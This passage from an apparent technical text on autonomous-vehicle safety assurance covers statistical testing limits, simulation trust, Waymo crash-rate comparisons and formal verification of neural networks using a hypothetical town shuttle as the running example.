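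These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, and the alert could have warned the company before the streets filled with stationary cars. But somebody has to mark the blackout in time, and the message has to reach the cars. A car that asks for confirmation less often will also sometimes cross when a person would have told it to wait, so engineers need to check that the update hasn't caused more collisions while reducing blocked junctions. Waymo did not say at the March hearing when it would have more capacity to respond. In July, NHTSA's head was still calling on driverless-car companies to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency workers.

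The shuttles' operator can test its correction without waiting for a power cut. On a quiet morning, it could make all 20 shuttles request help at once, switch off the control room's main power, and measure how long each shuttle takes to reach a safe place. It should repeat the test after any change to the software, the route or the number of operators. The engineers should also add every real failure to the hazard analysis, along with similar failures that have not happened yet. After a power cut, for example, they should ask what the shuttles would do in a flood or a large evacuation, when the roads are crowded and every vehicle needs help at once.

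## Testing, simulation and how much they can prove

The shuttle's design now depends on several numbers that need checking, such as how often the detector may miss a person and how often the guard may fail to brake. Tests can support these numbers, but confirming a very low failure rate takes far more testing than most people expect.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 3/p trials, the chance is about 5%. A system with a failure rate of p or higher therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting through that many trials without failing. If a system does get through them, engineers say they have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant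 average rate.

Suppose the town will accept one serious collision per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet meets this limit requires 3 million hours of operation without a serious collision, which takes 37.5 years at 80,000 hours a year. A single serious collision in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 59 years.

A fleet whose true rate of serious collisions is a tenth of the limit would still have a 26% chance of having at least one in 3 million hours and so failing the test. A fleet exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time.

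Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation popularized this kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years.

### What a guard changes

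Suppose the shuttle's detector is weaker than before and misses one person in 1,000. At one encounter an hour, the guard has to act once per 1,000 hours. If it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these cases, the fleet will have less than one collision per million hours, which meets the target even if every collision is serious. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 such cases without a failure would show that the guard is this reliable.

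The fleet would produce only 80 calls a year in service, so 3,000 would again take 37.5 years. The guard saves time only because engineers can stage calls, for example by pulling a dummy into the shuttle's path with the detector switched off. At 20 staged calls a day, they would reach 3,000 in 150 days. They can use ordinary service to measure how often the guard has to act. If they counted 80 calls in the first year, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.2 per 1,000 hours, so they need a small margin elsewhere.

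It is difficult to make the staged calls representative. Bloomfield and Rushby call statistical testing very demanding even for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Testers must select cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use. Their equipment must reproduce the real environment, and they need a reliable way to tell a pass from a failure. For the guard, the right mix again consists of the people the detector misses.

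Suppose one real call in 50 comes in heavy spray, which hides people from the camera and makes the guard's radar fail half the time. The guard then fails on at least one call in 100, ten times the limit. Engineers who staged all 3,000 calls on dry days would miss this, but if they staged 60 of them in heavy spray, the guard would fail on about 30. They should therefore collect the detector's real misses from test drives and reproduce their conditions on the track.

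Repeating a test also adds less evidence than it seems to. If engineers stage 300 situations ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the situation, they have little more than 300 independent trials. That supports a limit of one failure in 100, not the one in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown, so an assessor doesn't have to assume that the tests are independent.

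Before the first test, the engineers should write down the claim, the mix of situations, the number of trials and the definition of a failure. Otherwise they will be tempted to dismiss an unfavorable result as unrealistic. A result worth putting in the safety case might read: "In 3,000 staged calls, drawn in proportion to the detector's recorded misses, the guard always stopped the shuttle before contact. We are 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such call in 1,000."

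### Adding confidence from the design

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers know about how a system works. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after the tests. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be optimistic in ways that no evidence supports.

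Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the design evidence supports. The assessor then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits that statement. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied a version of this method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

Suppose the shuttle's assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the rate of serious collisions is at most one per 10 million hours. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% probability that the rate is exactly one per 10 million hours and a 10% probability that it is just above the target of one per million. A shuttle that misses the target so narrowly could still complete a long test without a serious collision. The odds that the shuttle misses its target start at 10 to 90. After n million hours without a serious collision, the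 assessor multiplies these odds by e^(−0.9n). For the assessor to be 95% confident that the shuttle meets its target, the odds must fall to 5 to 95, which takes 830,000 hours.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed | Years of the fleet's running |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 41 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 22 |
| 90% | 830,000 | 10 |
| 94% | 210,000 | 2.7 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs more test hours than the zero-failure rule requires, so weak design evidence does not reduce the testing. Raising that confidence from 80% to 94% cuts the testing by seven-eighths, but few people could explain why their confidence was 94% rather than 80%. Engineers might defend a high figure for a simple guard by pointing to its design and verification, but for a neural network they would have to defend it without a full specification or a readable implementation. *Safety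 Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore predicts that the method will make testing feasible only where confidence is already relatively high. The tests must also use the software version that the claim is about.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimistic results. It also rejects the common shortcut of extrapolating from a fall in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. Drivers may take over less often because the software has improved, but also because the roads are easier or the drivers have relaxed. Zhao and colleagues fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's road tests and recommended using them to help plan tests.

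### Who bears the early risk

A new service can also build up its evidence as it grows, which is called bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a product that needs assurance for a billion hours over its whole life but runs for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support the first year. That year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on, provided conditions stay much the same.

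Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the practice ethically sound because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers it. Koopman does accept bootstrapping when it starts from justified confidence in the design, and not merely from a run of luck.

Their answer depends on how engineers express the early risk. Suppose they require a 95% chance that the first year passes without a serious collision. For the full fleet, this limits the rate to about 0.64 per million hours, which is within the target. For a pilot with two shuttles, the same requirement allows 6.4 per million hours. The pilot would probably have no serious collisions, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one of its shuttles could face over six times the accepted risk without having agreed to take part in a trial. The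 engineers should therefore apply the hourly limit from the first day. While their evidence is limited, they can meet it by running the shuttles more slowly or putting an attendant on board.

### Choosing scenarios and searching for failures

Most hours on the road are uneventful, so engineers concentrate their tests on difficult situations. One way is to test combinations of conditions. The five factors used earlier for the shuttle's data (light, weather, type of person, distance and concealment) make 432 combinations. Covering every pair of conditions could take as few as about 24 scenarios, but these may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when a wheelchair user is half hidden at dusk.

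Coverage helps engineers find gaps, but the share of scenarios a system fails is not its failure rate in use. If the shuttle passes 990 out of 1,000 scenarios, the ten failures may all occur in situations that arise once a century, or one may occur whenever low sun blinds its camera on January mornings. To estimate a failure rate, engineers must weight each scenario by how often it occurs, and they cannot do this for scenarios missing from their list.

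Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in a simulation and then corrects the results for how much more often they occur. Suppose one person in 100,000 runs out from behind a van at very short range, and the shuttle hits a tenth of those who do. The true rate is one collision per million encounters, so engineers would need 100 million ordinary runs to see about 100 collisions. Instead, they make half of the simulated people run out, and see about 500 collisions in 10,000 runs. People ran out 50,000 times too often, so the engineers divide 500 by 50,000 and get 0.01 collisions in 10,000 runs, or one per million.

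The method can fail badly if engineers concentrate on the wrong condition. Suppose low sun also affects one encounter in 50,000 and causes a collision in a fifth of them, but the engineers haven't made it more common in their simulation. They would have about a 96% chance of seeing no such collision in 10,000 runs, in which case their estimate would stay near one per million when the true figure is five. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some popular methods can dangerously underestimate a probability in this way, with no diagnostic sign of the error. It proposes first using a neural network to map the whole region of failures, then sampling around the most important points in it.

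Simulating a camera adds another problem, because a detector may make different mistakes on simulated images than on real ones. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) replaces the images with a perception-error model, a statistical description of the detector's mistakes in different situations. In tests on automated braking, the method efficiently estimated the probability of rare failures. For the shuttle, such a model would have to reproduce misses that last for many frames, since treating each miss as independent would greatly overstate the detector's reliability.

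Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. A learning algorithm controls the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors. It earns a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each improbable move, so it learns to favour plausible behaviour, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, over erratic running. Researchers applied the method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems in 2015. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that it can find failures without simplifying the scenario. Designers can repair the failures it finds, but the method does not produce a failure rate. If a search finds nothing, there may still be failures in scenarios the algorithm did not try.

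### How far to trust a simulator

A simulator can make a safe system crash or a dangerous one pass. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 test runs of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. The software crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver, even though the simulator gave it a perfect list of surrounding objects, which no real car has. The paper presents the result as evidence that its simulator can estimate crash rates. But without a comparison on the road, a rate this high could reflect poor software, unrealistic traffic or a faulty connection between the software and the simulator.

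*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested driving systems in pure simulation, with a real vehicle connected to a simulation, in mixed reality (which combines real and virtual elements) and in real-world runs. It compared how the vehicle moved, what it perceived and how it behaved in each. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures of the real-world runs, and it came closest to them on every measure. The paper concludes that tests need to keep the complexity of real sensors. The shuttle's engineers could do this by driving a real shuttle on a closed track and adding virtual pedestrians to its camera images.

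Engineers also have to keep the data used to build a simulator separate from the data used to check it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on the difference between simulated and real runs, distinguishes the two. A simulator built from the shuttle's street recordings may look convincing but still predict the wrong braking distance on a wet day that the recordings did not include.

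The zero-failure rule also applies to checking the simulator. If engineers take 300 encounters that the simulator classifies as safe and repeat them on a track, and the shuttle stops in time in all of them, they can be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 1% of such encounters. A million simulated runs without a failure would not lower that 1% limit, because they would all share the simulator's errors.

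Engineers can justify more trust in simulated braking than in simulated tests of a detector. If measured and simulated stopping distances agree within 20 centimetres at several speeds, they will probably agree at the speeds in between on the same surface. Engineers cannot interpolate like this for a detector, so they need real images for most claims about it. They can rely on simulation for braking, timing and the queue for the remote operator.

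### What robotaxi crash records show

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated ten years earlier. This is enough to compare several kinds of crash with human driving, but the comparison requires more than dividing crashes by miles.

Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, had to report even scrapes until 2025. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet that counts each of its own crashed cars must be compared with the second figure.

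*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with a human baseline. The baseline came from police reports and mileage in the areas where the taxis ran. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where the taxis' rate was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87–99%).

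In *Rise of the machines*, a newer study submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, rather than relying on Waymo's way of counting. They compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. The expected numbers below are calculated from their crash rates for human drivers.

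| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash worth reporting | 64 | 203 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 4.2 | 24% (3–169%) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 2.5 | 119% (38–369%) |
| Death | 0 | 1.1 | No useful estimate |

The first two results are clear. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists could reflect anything from a large improvement on human drivers to a rate well above theirs. The absence of deaths is almost no evidence of an improvement, because human drivers would have had a 33% chance of no deaths over that distance.

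Waymo's longer record narrows some of these ranges. Over 271.3 million miles, its taxis had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from its human baseline, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. If the baseline is exact, three such crashes imply a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

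The main uncertainty is the human crash rate used as the baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the difference is because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 90% lower than the human rate on its own baseline and 76% lower in the study by Teoh and colleagues, so the size of the benefit depends on the baseline, but Waymo's rate was lower with either one.

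Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since nearly half of the Waymo taxis in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. This cannot explain the whole difference, because crashes that inflated an airbag were 82% rarer as well, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. A more serious limitation is that outperforming the average driver does not show that a taxi drives as well as a competent and careful driver.

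These studies establish that Waymo's taxis have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities studied, but they don't settle how the two compare on deaths, on motorways or in snow. At the rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times in 271 million miles, so only a very large improvement would be detectable. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how well the simulator represents the crashes.

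They also don't establish anything about other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report crashes, but this does not show how often each company's cars crash.

The shuttles will need their own safety record. At an average of 15 km/h, the fleet covers about 750,000 miles a year. If the human crash rates in the study by Teoh and colleagues applied on its route, the fleet would need 2.7 years without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its injury-crash rate was lower than the average driver's. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 180 years without one.

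## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined set, even an infinite one, whereas a test of any length covers only the inputs that occur during it. For a neural network f, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and try to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A program called a verifier may complete the proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or run out of time.

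Suppose a small network set the shuttle's braking force from two numbers, the shuttle's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers could define the input set X as every speed from 0 to 6.9 metres per second and every distance from 0 to 30 metres, and require full braking whenever the obstacle is within the stopping distance. For the pedestrian detector, X would have to be the set of all images of people, which nobody can specify formally.

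### A proof by hand

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a network with two such units and one input, x, between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, bound propagation, passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and so can't both output 1.

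Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, so y never exceeds 1.

Linear relaxation can keep track of the shared input without splitting. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these upper bounds cancels x and shows that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.

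Straight lines are not always enough. If the plus sign becomes a minus, the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method with a small network that also returns its own input. Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds the input. The true difference is always 0, but the methods give these upper bounds on it:

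| Method | Upper bound on output minus input |
|---|---|
| Ranges only | 2 |
| Straight lines with a poor choice of slope | 1 |
| Straight lines with the best slope | 0.5 |
| Splitting at x = 0 | 0 |

The slope matters because the calculation now needs a line below ReLU(−x). Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 (measured against −x) is valid. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of 1, while a slope of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5.

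Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds with straight lines, splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeats this on each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a guide to a 2026 commercial toolbox, describes a family of algorithms that use these ideas. CROWN uses straight lines, α-CROWN also searches for the best slopes, and β-CROWN adds splitting. The first two are incomplete, so they may fail to prove a true property. β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks, so it can prove or disprove any property with enough time and memory.

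Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) and mixed-integer programming are older exact methods that are also complete. SMT combines a search through logical cases with a solver for arithmetic constraints. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on) and passes the resulting constraints to an optimiser. With any exact method, a network with n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

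### ACAS Xu

The standard test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a huge table of advice in advance, and researchers compressed an early version about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, explain that the system chooses among the networks according to its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

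- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder

The network calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the lowest score wins. The choices are clear of conflict (COC), a weak left or right turn (WL, WR), and a strong left or right turn (SL, SR). One property requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. In symbols, for every input with

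ρ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ ρ₂, |θ| ≤ ε, |ψ| ≥ π − ε, and both speeds within chosen limits,

the network must satisfy

min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR) < y_COC,

where ε is a small angle and each y is a score.

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex, an SMT solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. During its search, it lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, and many units never need splitting. Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, although the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished.

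Current tools are much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports tests of ten properties in 186 combinations of property and network. Three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds for each combination, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, which together contained 553 networks and 3,618 instances. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances in the 24 main benchmarks. Some of its results were as follows:

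| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| YOLO, a simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Collins Aerospace network | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

A solved instance may show that the network is faulty. For traffic signs, every solved instance was a refutation, in which the tool found a slightly altered image that changed the network's answer. All six Collins Aerospace instances were also refutations. The organisers had not yet received a description of the Collins network's task, but it takes 1.2 million input values. These results show that verifiers can find faults in a system that uses realistically large images, but not that they can prove such a system correct.

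The YOLO network is the closest to the shuttle's detector. For each instance, the verifier tried to prove that at least one of the network's boxes would still identify the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. The images were only 52 pixels square, and a one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels. The benchmark's designers had also replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

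Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, and none for traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million parameters. Difficulty also depends on the size of the permitted change and on how the network was trained. Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this often makes it less accurate. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verifier proved that the network would still answer correctly if every pixel changed by up to two brightness levels out of 255. When the developers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of up to eight levels, its accuracy fell to 57.2%, with proofs for only 35.5% of the photographs. Such a loss of accuracy would be unacceptable in the shuttle's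 detector.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool that finished second, in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, which wrote most of the code. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points in the main track, against 2,344 for the winner and 1,814 for the tool in third place, and had no penalties for wrong answers. It relies on published techniques, including some that the winner's developers invented, so its result mainly shows that building a competitive verifier now takes much less work. Independent checks also become more important, because a safety case may soon rely on a verifier whose code few people have read.

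### When the verifier is wrong

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the instances in a sentence-classification benchmark, but its 86 wrong answers reduced its score to zero. The penalty is reasonable because an engineer who receives a false proof may stop looking for the fault, whereas a timeout leaves the question open.

The organisers can penalise a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result could be a real advance or a bug. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Another benchmark tests for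 false proofs by including counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and the winner made its only penalised mistake there.

In the long term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Sha's sorting example relies on the same kind of simple check.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed network, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards leaves 0. Subtracting first gives 1. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so their results may differ. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out that verifiers typically treat the arithmetic as exact, which can invalidate their guarantees.

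Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in use. The networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were deliberately sabotaged, the attack mainly concerns manufacturers that buy networks from suppliers they do not fully trust. In an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to matter when an output lies very close to the limit. If a counterexample breaks the output limit only when the competition's organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, they now award points for it but do not use it to penalise tools that proved the property.

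The shuttle's engineers could leave a margin in each property and repeat important checks on the shuttle's own computer. They could also use a network that calculates with whole numbers, because the order of addition then does not affect the result, as long as no sum exceeds the computer's range.

### Networks that steer a vehicle

The proofs so far concern a single output. When a network steers a vehicle, each output affects the next input, so engineers need to analyse the network together with the vehicle's motion. Such closed-loop analysis usually calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after each step, and checks that it includes no unsafe states.

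Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from every near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They stepped back one second at a time, calculating which states could have led there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. They also generously assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed.

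Even so, Bak and Tran found near collisions within about a minute, and confirmed them on the original networks without the rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the path of an aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where the angle to it jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the bad advice.

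Random simulation also found near collisions, an average of 17 in each batch of 1.5 million encounters at the same height, but it missed the more extreme ones. Across 150 million encounters, it found no near collision involving a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. A manufacturer could make the proof more relevant by building the rounding into the product, which usually reduces performance slightly.

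Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four closed-loop tools on 12 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| An aircraft receives climb and descent advice near another aircraft | Proved for the two slower starting descents and refuted for the two faster ones, with an average pilot response |
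| A drone with four rotors climbs to a set height and stays there | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes; a third failed |
| A spacecraft obeys a speed limit that falls as it approaches another | No tool solved it |

In the aircraft task, under the worst-case pilot response, the tools could prove the safety property only for the slowest descent. The refutations are not actual near collisions, because the property requires vertical separation even when the aircraft are at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

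Small errors in the analysis can grow rapidly in a loop. Suppose the shuttle is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane and its controller halves this offset at each step, leaving at most a millimetre after ten steps. A crude analysis that treats the offset and its correction as unrelated would subtract a correction of −0.5 to 0.5 metres from an offset of −1 to 1, giving a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, it would put the shuttle up to 58 metres from the centre. Good tools track the relationship between offset and correction, but they can still lose precision. For the spacecraft, simulated paths looked stable while one tool's reachable set grew out of control.

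The networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and the starting conditions often cover only a narrow range. In the car-following task, for example, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. The tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025. Closed-loop proof is therefore realistic for a small speed or steering controller, but far from feasible for a camera-based detector in traffic.

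Engineers can train a controller to be easier to verify. On a navigation task, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about its position. Engineers must also model the timing correctly. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into its target range in time, while a fourth found a violation because it modeled the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. A model of the shuttle would have to include its rate of ten frames a second and its half-second delay.

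### Probabilistic guarantees

Two other methods work on networks of any size but give guarantees with a probability attached. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. A small alteration to the image changes the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

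R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and p is more than one half. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to all the pixel values.

With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, and changing each one by even a single brightness level out of 255 gives an alteration of 0.68, which is outside the guarantee.

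The method assumes that the noise follows the stated distribution, that the copies are independent and that the deployed system uses the majority vote, but it assumes nothing about where the image came from. The remaining uncertainty is in p, which engineers have to estimate. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, they need to run the network on 688 noisy copies and get the same answer every time. At ten frames a second, the shuttle would have to run the network almost 7,000 times a second.

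Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Suppose engineers record a detector's largest distance error in each of 999 encounters with pedestrians, and the 990th smallest of these errors is 0.6 metres. In the next encounter, there is at least a 99% chance that the detector's largest error will be no more than 0.6 metres, because that error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of those places are within the limit.

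This reasoning requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 encounters is equally likely. Snow, a software update or a new bus stop could break that assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all encounters, so the detector could be badly wrong about the one person in 200 who uses a wheelchair and still meet the 99% figure. For the shuttle's limit of five failures in a million, engineers would need at least 199,999 recorded encounters, or two and a half years of fleet operation.

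Two tools in VNN-COMP 2026 used conformal prediction, one of them to handle larger networks. A verifier can draw random inputs from X, so they are exchangeable by design. The guarantee then covers other random inputs from X, but it doesn't rule out a rare bad input that an attacker could search for.

### Robust is not the same as correct

The main objection to verifying perception is that a detector can be robust around sample images and still fail to recognise people. The YOLO proofs show that certain detections hold under small changes to certain images, but they don't cover a person who looks different from anyone in those images.

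The sets around the images can also be extremely small. The MetaRoom benchmark models the movement of a robot's camera indoors, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 instances. But the camera moves only, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the shuttle travels at top speed in less than two millionths of a second.

One way to specify the images in a verification problem is to define them indirectly, through a second network that generates them. Researchers trained a network to generate the view from a taxiing aircraft's camera from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the network that steers the aircraft, making a single network with four inputs whose ranges engineers can easily specify. Several tools settled all 60 verification instances, proving 59 and disproving one. Each proof covers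 every image the generator can produce within the specified ranges. It applies to a real taxiway only if the generator can produce everything the camera might see, so engineers have to validate the generator as they would a simulator. Two numbers might be enough to describe the variation in surroundings on an empty taxiway, but they would not be enough to describe every pedestrian in a town.

Another reply is that verification can reveal faults even when its proofs are limited. If a verifier finds that a slight change in brightness makes the network stop detecting a person, that is a real fault, even if engineers cannot define what a person looks like. Engineers can also prove that a particular detection holds under every uniform brightness change within a given range, which would address one known cause of unstable output but not the others.

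The most useful reply accepts the objection and applies proof to a different part of the system. The shuttle's engineers could prove that its braking controller always stops in time, provided that the detector reports every obstacle and places it within 0.6 metres of its true position. This is feasible because the controller has only a few numerical inputs, so the engineers can define the full set of inputs the proof must cover. They would then use statistical tests to estimate how often the detector fails to meet these conditions. The shuttle would still need its backup sensor for people the detector misses, but the proof removes one source of doubt and shows exactly which errors the testers need to count.

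### Matching the method to the component

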